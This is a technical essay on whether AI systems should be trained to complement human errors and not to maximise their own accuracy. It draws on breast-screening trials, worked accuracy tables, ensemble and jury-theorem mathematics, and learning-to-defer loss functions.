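# Training AI to cover human errors instead of maximising its own accuracy

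## The question and how a human-AI team is scored

A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system whose judgments together produce one decision. Hospitals use such teams to read scans, and lenders and courts use them to judge the risk that a borrower will default or a defendant will reoffend. Developers usually train the AI as if it would work alone, to be right on as many cases as possible. They could instead train it to be right on the cases the person tends to get wrong, and accept more mistakes elsewhere. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) compares the choice to doubles tennis, where the best-ranked player is not necessarily the best partner.

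In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and the programme recalls the woman for further tests if they find something suspicious. A second reader catches cancers that the first one misses, but also doubles the work, and experienced readers are scarce. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing whether software can replace the second reader. Suppose a developer offers two versions of such software. One makes few mistakes, but nearly all of them are on the faint tumours that radiologists also overlook. The other makes more mistakes, mostly on scans that a radiologist finds easy. To choose between them, a clinic has to know how the radiologist and the software will divide the work, as well as how often each version is wrong.

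### Three ways to share the work

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies covering about a million screening examinations and grouped them by the software's role in the reading. The groups roughly match the three forms of teamwork in general research on human-AI decisions: deferral, advice and merging.

Under deferral, a rule sends each case either to the AI or to the person. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* describes a Dutch study that tried this on past mammograms. The software produced a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of how certain that probability was. Where it was certain, it decided whether to recall the woman, and two radiologists read everything else. This saved labour, since the software decided 38% of the examinations, and accuracy barely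 changed. Per 1,000 examinations, the hybrid approach found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.6 women, against 6.7 and 23.9 with ordinary double reading. A deferral rule can also exploit a difference in skill. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scans, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring, so a decision rule divided the patients between them.

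When an AI only gives advice, the person makes every decision. In screening, the software marks suspicious regions on the image or displays a score, and the radiologist decides how much notice to take. Bansal and colleagues studied a simpler version in which the person either accepts the AI's recommendation or ignores it and solves the case alone. Reliance is the extent to which people follow advice, whether it is right or wrong.

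In merging, both parties answer separately and a formula combines their answers. The simplest formula is to recall a woman if either the radiologist or the software flags her scan. In a simulation on 17,884 German examinations, included in a review by Sossavi and colleagues, this rule found as many cancers as two radiologists did but recalled up to 25% of the women instead of 13%. More refined formulas weigh each answer by its confidence. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents one for labelling photographs. It combines a person's label and confidence rating (low, medium or high) with the probabilities that an image classifier assigns to every possible label, and computes which label is most likely to be correct. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts this method to language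 models.

Real arrangements mix these forms. In the most common design in the screening review, the software replaces one radiologist, and another human steps in whenever the software and the remaining radiologist disagree. Still, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) point out in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that deferral is somewhat different, because only one party's judgment counts on a given case, whereas advice and merging start from two judgments that someone or something has to reconcile. If a radiologist never sees the scans that the software handles, nobody knows what the radiologist would have said about them. This matters for scoring because comparing possible teams requires joint data, that is, records of the person's answer, the AI's answer and the truth on the same cases. Where the AI gives advice, the person has to record their own answer before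 seeing the advice.

### Four kinds of case

With joint data, every case falls into one of four groups: both parties are right, only the person is right, only the AI is right, or both are wrong. For example, a person working without the AI might be right on 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Model A is right on 900 of them, and 90 of its 100 errors are on cases the person also gets wrong. Model B is right on only 850, but just 20 of its 150 errors are on cases the person also gets wrong.

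| Number of cases out of 1,000 | Person and model A | Person and model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 790 | 670 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 130 |
| Only the AI right | 110 | 180 |
| Both wrong | 90 | 20 |

The basic measures all come from this table. Standalone accuracy is the share of cases the AI gets right alone, which is 90% for A and 85% for B. Opportunity is the share of cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong, which is 1% for A and 13% for B. It is the most the person can add by supplying right answers that the AI lacks. Adding opportunity to standalone accuracy gives the oracle ceiling, the accuracy of an imaginary team that picks the right answer whenever either party has it, which is 91% with A and 98% with B.

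The measured ceiling on a team's score can be close to the AI's own score. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared lay people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 952 test questions about knowledge, long texts and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of them and the opportunity was 8.9%, so even a perfect referee could have raised the team's score only to 77.8%.

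What separates A from B is error correlation, the degree to which two parties tend to be wrong on the same cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, define it as the ordinary statistical correlation between "the person is wrong" and "the AI is wrong", each scored 1 or 0 on every case. Written out, with *e* for an error rate, it is

correlation = (share both wrong − *e*(person) × *e*(AI)) ÷ √[*e*(person)(1 − *e*(person)) × *e*(AI)(1 − *e*(AI))].

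The person is wrong on a fifth of all cases, so if model A's errors were unrelated to the person's, the two would share about 20 errors. They share 90, which gives a correlation of 0.58 between their errors. Model B would share 30 errors with the person by chance but shares 20, a correlation of −0.07. A second opinion is most useful when this correlation is low, and this applies to juries and groups of voting models as much as to human-AI teams.

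There is some evidence that people and machines err differently even without special training. Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and an image classifier, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two classifiers. But these correlations are for the confidence underlying the answers, not for the errors, so we cannot tell from them whether a typical classifier is more like A or B.

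### Settling the disagreements

An oracle ceiling assumes a referee who always knows which party is right, which actual teams don't have. When the two parties disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If the team keeps every answer on which they agree, its score therefore depends only on how it settles the disagreements. If *q* is the share of disagreements that the team settles correctly, then team accuracy, the share of cases that the final decision gets right, is the share on which both are right plus *q* times the share on which they disagree. The person and model A are both right on 790 cases and disagree on 120, so together they get 790 + 120*q* cases right. The person and model B are both right on 670 and disagree on 310, so they get 670 + 310*q* right.

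| Share of disagreements settled correctly (*q*) | Team with A | Team with B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 850 | 825 |
| 60% | 862 | 856 |
| 70% | 874 | 887 |
| 80% | 886 | 918 |
| 90% | 898 | 949 |
| 100% | 910 | 980 |

If *q* is the same for both teams, they tie when 190*q* = 120, or *q* ≈ 63%. Above that, B is the better partner despite its 50 extra errors.

But assuming the same *q* for both models favours B. A person who always follows model A settles 110 of the 120 disagreements correctly, a *q* of 92%, while a person who always follows model B settles 180 of 310 correctly, or 58%. An organisation that owns model A can therefore get 900 right answers with no human effort, so B's team has to beat 900. It does so when 670 + 310*q* exceeds 900, which requires a *q* above about 74%. If *q* is between 63% and 74% with either model, B makes the better teammate, but the best plan is still to let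 A work alone.

The same arithmetic shows that a team can meet the usual standard of success and still be less accurate than a different AI alone. That standard, complementarity, requires the team to be more accurate than both the person alone and its own AI alone. Many studies show only that the team beats the person. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains that this is easy, because a person can improve simply by always following a more accurate AI. With model A, the team beats the unaided person once *q* passes 8%. Beating the AI as well is much harder with A, where *q* must exceed 92%, than with B, where it must exceed only 58%. Yet a team with B at a *q* of 65% would achieve complementarity with 871 or 872 right answers, which is still fewer than A gets alone.

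Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, raise this worry in general terms: complementarity is a relative measure, so two poor judges can achieve it by doing less badly together than either does alone. They add that it can only be computed once the truth is known, so it cannot be used to decide whom to believe on the next case.

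Campagner and colleagues published counts from which *q* can be calculated. In one of their seven medical data sets, radiologists diagnosed knee scans, saw the output of a simulated AI, then gave a final answer. Of 1,548 judgments, both parties were right at first on 958, only the AI on 284, only the radiologist on 223, and neither on 83. The oracle ceiling was about 95%, compared with 80% for the AI and 76% for the radiologists alone. The radiologists' final answers were 77% correct. They settled 248 of the 507 disagreements correctly, a *q* of 49%, but needed 56% to match the AI. They mostly kept their first answer, doing so in 202 of the 223 cases where only they had been right and 238 of the 284 where only the AI had been. Because the AI was simulated, the high ceiling reflects the design of the experiment and is not evidence about any trained model, but the radiologists' handling of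 the disagreements was real.

When a person and an AI disagree, how sure each one is offers a clue to who is right. How useful that clue is depends partly on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. A calibrated model that reports 70% confidence on a batch of cases is right on about 70% of them. Sarah Verboom, one of the researchers behind the Dutch screening study, told RSNA that neural networks tend to be overconfident, which is why that study used a separate measure of certainty.

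Calibration is also not enough for a team. If model A reported 90% confidence on each of the 1,000 cases, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its reports wouldn't show which 100 answers were wrong. *q* can rise only if confidence is lower on the errors than on the right answers. The dispute depends partly on whether any available signal reliably meets that condition.

### What the score leaves out

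Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but mistakes in screening are not equally serious. The Dutch data contained 41,469 examinations and 366 cancers, so a program that called every scan normal would have been right more than 99% of the time. Screening studies therefore report cancers found and women recalled separately. Bansal and colleagues use a payoff in which a correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points (β ≥ 1), and the team loses a further λ points whenever the person works the case out instead of accepting the AI's answer. A team can then score higher without becoming more accurate if the AI takes over cases that used to need human effort.

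The 1,000 cases are also simplified in that each allows only two answers. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) describes a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no tumour, when the patient in fact has a benign one. Both are wrong, so choosing between their answers fails. If the radiologist looks at the region the AI relied on and compares it with the patient's history, the two may reach the diagnosis that neither had. This kind of discussion can take a team above the oracle ceiling. It can also make the team's results worse, because people sometimes abandon an answer that both they and the AI had right. The knee radiologists did so 11 times, and only once corrected an answer that both had got wrong.

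Developers and researchers disagree about which of these quantities training should try to improve. One view is that the AI should be trained on the team's result, so that it learns to be right where the person is wrong, as model B is. The main alternative is to make the AI as accurate as possible by itself, like model A, and leave any combining to a rule fitted afterwards. A third view is that an AI may give up a little accuracy if people can then predict when it will fail and so settle more of the disagreements correctly.

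## What ensemble and jury theory say about shared errors

The comparison of models A and B treats every answer as either right or wrong. But many judgments are numbers, such as the width of a tumour, and a numerical error has a direction as well as a size. When a team averages its members' numbers, an exact formula gives the value of a partner who errs in a different direction. The formula comes from research on ensembles, which are groups of models that produce one joint output. Shared errors are also harmful in the theory of voting, which dates from the eighteenth century, but that theory is much less useful for a team of two.

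### Averaging two estimates

Suppose a tumour is 10 millimetres wide, a radiologist measures it as 8, and the clinic averages the radiologist's figure with an AI's. An AI that estimates 9 brings the average to 8.5, with a squared error of 2.25. An AI that estimates 13 is three times as far from the truth, but it brings the average to 10.5, with a squared error of 0.25.

Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the formula behind these figures, which researchers call the ambiguity decomposition. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives a short version of the proof. Let *y* be the truth, *p*ⱼ the estimate of member *j*, and *p̄* the average of all the estimates. Each member's error splits into the error of the average and the member's distance from the average:

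*p*ⱼ − *y* = (*p̄* − *y*) + (*p*ⱼ − *p̄*).

Square both sides and take the mean over all members. The cross term, 2(*p̄* − *y*) times the mean of (*p*ⱼ − *p̄*), vanishes because distances from an average sum to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

(*p̄* − *y*)² = mean of (*p*ⱼ − *y*)² − mean of (*p*ⱼ − *p̄*)².

The squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the members' spread. For the radiologist who measures 8, whose own squared error is 4, the formula works out as follows.

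| AI's estimate | AI's squared error | Average of both squared errors | Spread | Team's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 13 | 9 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |

The estimates 9 and 11 are equally accurate, but averaging 11 with the radiologist's 8 gives a ninth of the squared error that averaging 9 does. Even a perfect AI is not the best partner here, because the average of its 10 and the radiologist's 8 keeps half of the radiologist's error. A clinic with a perfect AI would have no reason to average, though. The formula guarantees only that the average does at least as well as the typical member. The average can still do worse than the best member, as it does when the AI estimates 9 or 10.

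Krogh and Vedelsby used the fact that the spread can be computed without knowing the truth. Since the team's squared error cannot be negative, the members' average squared error is at least as large as the spread. So if a radiologist and an AI differ widely on a tumour, at least one of them must be far off, but close agreement could mean that both are right or that both made the same mistake.

Forecasting researchers apply a similar idea when they score models. *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (2024) measures a model's importance by how much the ensemble's accuracy changes when that model is left out, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) ranks AI forecasters by how much worse the next-best team is without them. In the tumour example, the radiologist alone has a squared error of 4. Adding the AI that estimates 13 lowers the team's squared error by 3.75, while adding the AI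 that estimates 9 lowers it by 1.75. Ranking by standalone accuracy would put the second AI first.

If an ensemble's members are all the same kind of model and share the same systematic error, averaging reduces only their random scatter. Similarly, two radiologists who both tend to measure 2 millimetres short cannot correct each other, however many scans they read. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that an ensemble's systematic error is smaller than its members' average when the members' typical answers differ, as they may when the models are of different types. The typical answers of a person and an AI can also differ.

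The clinic could also give the two estimates unequal weights. Suppose neither party errs systematically in one direction. Let *s* be the AI's typical error and *S* the person's (both as standard deviations), and let *r* be the correlation between their numerical errors. Minimising the expected squared error of the weighted average gives the person a weight of

(*s*² − *rsS*) ÷ (*s*² + *S*² − 2*rsS*).

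The person's best weight falls to zero when *r* reaches *s*/*S*, so a person whose typical error is twice the AI's adds nothing once the correlation reaches 0.5. At a correlation of 0.2, that person's best weight is about 14%. This weighting lowers the expected squared error by about 9% compared with the AI alone, whereas equal weights would raise it by 45%. Krogh and Vedelsby likewise point out that a member of an ensemble can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the others, that its best weight is zero.

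### Training networks to err differently

Developers normally train each member of an ensemble to reduce its own squared error, which ignores the spread. Liu and Yao took a different approach in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999). They trained all the networks at the same time and added a penalty to each network's training loss for erring in the same direction as the others. The aim was errors that are negatively correlated, rather than merely unrelated. For network *i*, with output *f*ᵢ, ensemble average *f̄* and truth *t*, one version of the loss is

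½(*f*ᵢ − *t*)² + λ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*) × [sum of (*f*ⱼ − *f̄*) over the other networks].

The first term is the network's own error, and the second is the penalty, scaled by λ. Since all the networks' differences from the average sum to zero, those of the other networks sum to −(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*), and the penalty simplifies to −λ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)². It rewards a network for moving away from the group's average.

Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, worked out what this does during training. Each step changes the network's output in proportion to

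(*f*ᵢ − *t*) − λ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

and in the direction that shrinks it. At λ = 0, only the network's own error counts. At λ = 1, the terms in *f*ᵢ cancel and leave *f̄* − *t*, the error of the whole ensemble. Every network then adjusts its output to correct the group's mistake, even if its own answer becomes less accurate. Values in between trade one goal against the other.

Brown and colleagues tested the method on 6,912 chemical compounds, using it to predict a property that affects how the body absorbs a drug. Twelve small networks had a mean squared error of 0.587 with the penalty and 0.769 without it. On Boston house prices, however, two older methods, bagging and boosting, did significantly better. Bagging trains each model on a different random sample of the data. Boosting trains models one after another and gives extra emphasis to cases that the earlier models got wrong. Boosting is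 perhaps the closest precedent for training an AI around a person's mistakes, since each new model has to work with earlier models that no longer change.

The penalty helped most in large ensembles of very simple networks, and its benefit shrank as the networks became more complex. A human-AI team has only two members, and both may be highly capable, so these gains are weak evidence of how well the method would work there. *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles* shows that when the penalty is raised to λ = 1, the ensemble trains as a single large model without regularisation, so it tends to fit the noise in its training data. In a human-AI team, that noise would include mistakes that the person won't repeat.

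### The person as a fixed member

Negative correlation learning adjusts every member, but a developer can adjust only the AI. So take the person's behaviour as given and look for the AI output that makes the average most accurate. Let *x* be everything the AI can see about a case, *T* the truth and *H* the person's answer. Given *x*, both *T* and *H* are still uncertain. If the AI outputs *a*, the team's answer is (*H* + *a*)/2 and its expected squared error is

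E[((*H* + *a*)/2 − *T*)² | *x*].

Setting the derivative with respect to *a* to zero gives (E[*H* | *x*] + *a*)/2 = E[*T* | *x*], and therefore

*a* = 2E[*T* | *x*] − E[*H* | *x*].

The best output is twice the expected truth minus the person's expected answer. Subtracting E[*T* | *x*] from both sides shows what this means for the AI's error:

*a* − E[*T* | *x*] = −(E[*H* | *x*] − E[*T* | *x*]).

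The AI should err by as much as the person is expected to, but in the opposite direction. If a radiologist typically measures a 10-millimetre tumour as 8, the AI should output 12.

Training such an AI would be simple with joint data. The team's squared error equals ¼(*a* − (2*T* − *H*))², so a developer could run an ordinary regression with 2*T* − *H* as the target instead of *T*. A more cautious developer could use the λ of negative correlation learning to keep part of the AI's own accuracy. If the person's answer stays fixed, the trained AI's error is −λ/(2 − λ) times the person's. At λ = 1 the AI outputs 12, and at λ = 0.5 it outputs about 10.7.

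This algebra assumes that the team takes a plain average. If the team gives the person's answer a weight of *w*, the AI's error should be −*w*/(1 − *w*) times the person's. With a weight of one quarter, the AI's error should be a third the size of the person's and in the opposite direction. If the AI's figure is only advice, the radiologist may adopt the 12 outright or dismiss it as absurd.

The AI can cancel only the predictable part of the person's error. If the radiologist's measurements of this tumour scatter around 8 with a standard deviation of 1, the team still has an expected squared error of 0.25. The correction is also specific to one person. If the same AI is paired with a colleague who measures the tumour as 12, the team's answer is 12 and its squared error is 4, whereas an AI that output 10 would have left a squared error of 1.

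A deeper difficulty is that the AI needs a good estimate of the truth before it can err by the right amount. To output 12, it must have learned, at least implicitly, that the tumour is about 10 millimetres wide and that the radiologist will measure about 8. A developer who had both estimates could let the AI output 10 and compute the team's answer as 10 + ½(*H* − 8), which equals the average of *H* and 12. The developer could also replace ½ with a better weight, depending on how much the radiologist's departures from 8 reveal about the tumour beyond what the AI can detect. If they reveal nothing more, the best weight is zero and the team should use the AI's estimate alone.

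The derivation supports training the AI to make errors opposite to the human's only when the averaging rule cannot change or the AI is too limited to learn both estimates well. In other cases, an accurate AI with a suitable combining formula can do at least as well.

### From numbers to yes-or-no answers

The same reasoning applies to probabilities if the team combines them using a rule that matches the measure of error. Wood and colleagues extended the ambiguity decomposition to other measures of error, each with its own combining rule. For the logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for confident wrong predictions, the rule amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds. Suppose the evidence supports an 80% probability of cancer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the radiologist reports 60%, or 1.5 to 1. The AI then has to report about 10.7 to 1, or 91%, for the combined odds to be 4 to 1. An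 AI that did this consistently would suit the team well, although its own probabilities would be badly calibrated.

Errors cannot cancel on a single yes-or-no question, because two voters who are both wrong give the same answer. Voters can differ only in which cases they get wrong, and whether this helps depends on where the errors fall. For example, two panels of three voters might each decide 100 cases by majority, with every voter right on 70 of them.

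| Number of cases out of 100 | Panel C | Panel D |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 40 | 55 |
| Two right, one wrong | 45 | 0 |
| One right, two wrong | 0 | 45 |
| All three wrong | 15 | 0 |
| **Majority right** | **85** | **55** |

Both panels are unanimous on 55 cases and split on 45. In each panel, every pair of voters has an error correlation of 0.29. Yet panel C's majority vote is 15 percentage points more accurate than its members, while panel D's is 15 points less accurate.

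Brown and Kuncheva explain results like this by distinguishing helpful from harmful diversity. Disagreement is helpful when the majority outvotes wrong answers and harmful when it outvotes right ones. The majority's error rate is the average member's error rate, minus the share of all votes that were wrong but outvoted, plus the share that were right but outvoted. For panel C this is 30 − 15 + 0 = 15%, and for panel D it is 30 − 0 + 15 = 45%.

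This is why a general diversity score is a poor guide to a group's accuracy. Wood and colleagues report that Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared many such scores and found that none tracked ensemble accuracy better than the rest. Wood and colleagues also proved that when answers count only as right or wrong, no formula based on the members' answers alone can capture the effect of their disagreement, whatever rule combines the answers. That effect depends on which answers are correct, as it does for panels C and D. With averaging, by contrast, anyone can measure the useful spread without labels.

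More diversity can also lower the members' accuracy so much that the ensemble does worse. In one of Wood and colleagues' experiments, on recognising handwritten digits, an ensemble of small neural networks was considerably more diverse than an ensemble of larger ones, but the larger networks were so much more accurate individually that their ensemble did better. In another, they compared bagging with random forests, which make decision trees differ more by restricting the features each tree can use. The random forest did worse with few trees but overtook bagging as more were added. They conclude that developers should balance diversity against the members' own errors instead of maximising it. Likewise, training an AI partner to err on different cases from the person helps only if the AI doesn't lose too many right answers as a result.

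### Juries with common causes of error

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, assumes that all voters have the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd-sized group is more likely to be right the larger the group is, and the probability approaches 1. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three voters (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), 83.7% with five and 92.2% with eleven.

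Shared errors reduce this gain. If all three voters copy one shared judgment half the time, and that judgment is right 70% of the time, but they vote independently otherwise, the majority is right on 0.5 × 78.4% + 0.5 × 70% = 74.2% of cases. Adding more voters cannot raise this past 85%, because accuracy stays at 70% on the half of cases with a shared judgment. At the other extreme, if no two of the three voters ever err on the same case, the majority is always right. The voters are equally accurate in each example, and only the overlap of their errors differs.

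In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that voters who never influence each other can still have correlated errors, because they see the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or work in the same noisy room. For example, a poor-quality scan can mislead both a radiologist and an AI even if neither has seen the other's reading. An AI trained on radiologists' labels may also have picked up their blind spots. Language models may share errors with their users for a similar reason, since they learn from human writing.

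Later theorems show how much correlation a large group can tolerate. Boland (1989) studied voters who each follow an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise judge for themselves. When the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by judging independently and correctly. If voters judging alone are right 70% of the time, the majority of a large group can overrule a mistaken leader only if each voter follows the leader less than about 29% of the time. An AI that gives the same advice to every member of a panel plays much the same role as that leader.

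Ladha (1992) showed that the majority vote of a large group still approaches certainty of being right if the average correlation between voters is low enough. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved more generally that, with a suitable voting rule, large groups converge on the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. *Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2008) covers correlated voters who differ in ability. These results are reassuring for an electorate, but they depend on large groups, which a clinic doesn't have.

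Voters' errors may well be independent across cases with the same common causes, such as scans of the same quality and type. But the assumption that voters are competent then becomes doubtful, since on some types of case most voters are wrong more often than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It proposes assuming only that voters tend to be competent, meaning that their chance of being right exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Larger groups are then still more reliable, but not infallible.

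Suppose that 80% of cases are ordinary and each voter is right on 85% of them, while the other 20% are misleading and each voter is right on only 10% of them. Each voter is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of three is right about 76% of the time, and a very large group approaches 80%, because it gets nearly all the ordinary cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. Adding more voters of the same kind only makes the errors on misleading cases more certain. To exceed 80%, the group needs a member who is right on the misleading cases and has enough weight to override the others on them. That member could be an AI that makes extra mistakes on ordinary cases, where the others can outvote it.

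A common shorthand for these effects is the effective number of voters,

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the actual number and *r* is the average correlation between any two of them. It comes from the variance of an average. If all members have the same variance, the formula gives the number of independent members whose average would scatter equally little. Three members with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent ones. However large the group becomes, its effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, which in this case is 2.

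The correlations in confidence that Steyvers and colleagues estimated can be used in this formula. One person and one image classifier, with a correlation of about 0.4, are equivalent to 2 ÷ 1.4 = 1.43 independent judges. Two people, with a correlation of about 0.7, are equivalent to 2 ÷ 1.7 = 1.18, and even an unlimited number of people would be equivalent to only 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43. If the person and the classifier are equally accurate, adding one classifier to one person therefore reduces random error as much as adding an unlimited number of people. The calculation ignores systematic errors.

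The effective number is only a rough guide to the accuracy of a majority vote. Panels C and D both have an effective number of 1.9, but C's majority is right on 85% of cases and D's on 55%.

### Unequal votes, and a group of two

When some voters are more accurate than others, a simple majority can waste their skill. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two others 70%, and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 86.8% of cases, less than the best voter alone. Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best weights for independent voters. A voter who is right with probability *p* should get a weight of

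log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)),

and the group should choose the answer with the larger total. The reason is that independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a vote from the 90% voter shifts the odds by a factor of 9, while the two 70% voters together shift them by 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4. The best voter should therefore overrule the other two. If the best voter were right only 80% of the time, the factor would be 4 and the other two should prevail. The simple majority would then be right on 82.6% of cases, better than any of the three alone.

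A person and an AI have no majority when they disagree. If they settle disagreements by tossing a coin, their accuracy is exactly the average of their two accuracies, however much their errors overlap. Making different errors therefore helps a two-party vote only if disagreements are settled by a method more accurate than a coin toss, whereas it always helps somewhat when two numerical estimates are averaged.

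Optimal weights don't solve the problem either. With only two voters, the one with the larger weight wins every disagreement, so the weighted vote is the more accurate party's answer. The person would never overrule model A or model B, so each team would do exactly as well as its model alone and would get every case wrong where only the person is right. This holds however the person's and the model's errors are correlated, because the more accurate party is right on more than half of the disagreements.

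To recover some of those cases, the pair needs information about each one. A third reader can break ties, as in many screening programmes, but has to be right on the cases where the first two disagree. The pair can also weigh each party's confidence case by case. A radiologist who is 95% sure (odds of 19 to 1) would then overrule an AI that is 80% sure (4 to 1). Comparing odds this way is safe if the two judgments are independent given the truth, but Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) point out in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that nobody can guarantee this for a person and an algorithm. Without that guarantee, the pair has to learn from joint data which of them to believe on which cases.

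## The case for training the AI on the team's result

The first argument for training the AI on the team's result is that ordinary training can waste effort on cases the AI won't decide. For example, a rule learned from joint data might send every scan of a certain type to the radiologist. The software's conclusions about those scans would then make no difference, yet ordinary training gives them as much weight as any others.

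*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) argues that an AI should make its mistakes where the person will catch them and use its limited capacity on the cases that people find hard. Most AIs cannot be right on every case, because they have too little data or capacity, or because the person has evidence that the AI lacks. Bansal and colleagues make a similar argument about AIs that give advice. If people ignore the AI whenever it reports low confidence, its accuracy on those cases does not improve the team's result. The AI could give up some of that accuracy to be right more often where people accept its answer.

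*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) illustrates the point with two groups of cases and a model that can only separate the two possible answers with one straight line. The expert is always right on the larger group. No single line fits both groups, so a model trained on all the cases settles on a compromise that fits neither well. Suppose the groups contain 600 and 400 cases and the compromise is right on 75% of each. Alone, the model gets 750 cases right. If the expert takes the larger group, the team gets 600 + 300 = 900. A model trained only on the smaller group might be right on 95% of it and on half of the larger group. Alone, it gets 680 right, but its team gets 600 + 380 = 980.

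Choosing better between the compromise model and the expert would not close this gap. If the expert can only guess on the smaller group, even picking the right answer whenever either of them gives it would get only about 350 of that group's 400 cases right, for a total of 950 correct answers.

### The deferral objective

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, turned this idea into a training goal, which they called learning to defer. The AI looks at each case and either answers it or passes it to the person. If *s* is 1 when the AI passes and 0 when it answers, the loss on one case is

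(1 − *s*) × (the AI's loss) + *s* × (the person's loss).

The team's total error over the training data is the AI's error on the cases it keeps plus the person's error on the cases it hands over. Training adjusts the AI's answers and the rule for handing cases over, but not the person's answers.

An older method, rejection learning, gives the AI a fixed penalty for every case it passes to a person. Madras and colleagues proved that its objective is equivalent to the deferral objective if the person's loss is the same on every case. Otherwise the two can lead to opposite decisions. For example, a model might often miss melanomas without pigment. With a low enough penalty, rejection learning passes all such cases to a doctor. But if the model is wrong on 30% of them and the doctor on 40%, the deferral objective favours letting the model answer, however unsure it is.

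Madras and colleagues tested the method on simulated people. In one of their data sets, the task was to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. The simulated decision-maker was a second neural network that also received information on whether the defendant had reoffended violently. In one test they also reversed about 30% of its predictions for younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the AI. The AI learned to pass more of the older defendants' cases to the decision-maker, which was reliable on those cases, and the best teams were more accurate than either party alone.

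A simpler method fitted two thresholds to the scores of a finished model and passed every case between them to the simulated person. It did about as well when that person was more accurate than the model. It could not adapt to the person who was unreliable about younger defendants, because it used only the model's score and not the defendant's age. That supports using a better passing rule, though, which a developer could fit without retraining the model.

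### A substitute loss with a "defer" output

A deferral objective that simply counts mistakes is hard to minimise. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, and a small adjustment usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so the count is no guide to which adjustments would help. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag devised one that needs only a small change to an ordinary classifier.

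A classifier that chooses among *K* answers has *K* outputs, one for each. Mozannar and Sontag add one more, which stands for "defer". A standard function, the softmax, converts the *K* + 1 outputs into positive shares that sum to 1. The loss on a case is then

−log(share of the right answer) − [1 if the person is right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer").

When the person is wrong, the second term of the loss disappears and the network trains as an ordinary classifier. When the person is right, the loss rewards the network for assigning probability to both the right answer and "defer", which share the same fixed total. In use, the network defers whenever "defer" has the highest probability.

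The average loss over cases that look the same to the network shows why this leads to good decisions. It is −Σ *η*ᵢ log(share of *i*) − *m* log(share of "defer"), where *η*ᵢ is the probability that answer *i* is right and *m* is the probability that the person is right. This sum is smallest when each share is proportional to its weight, *η*ᵢ or *m*. The weights add up to 1 + *m*, so the best shares are *η*ᵢ/(1 + *m*) for each answer and *m*/(1 + *m*) for "defer". The network therefore defers when the person is more likely to be right than its own best answer.

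For example, 70% of scans with a certain appearance might show a malignant tumour and 30% a benign one. If the radiologist is right on 80% of these scans, the shares are 0.39 for malignant, 0.17 for benign and 0.44 for "defer", so the radiologist decides. If the radiologist is right on only 60%, the shares are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the network outputs "malignant".

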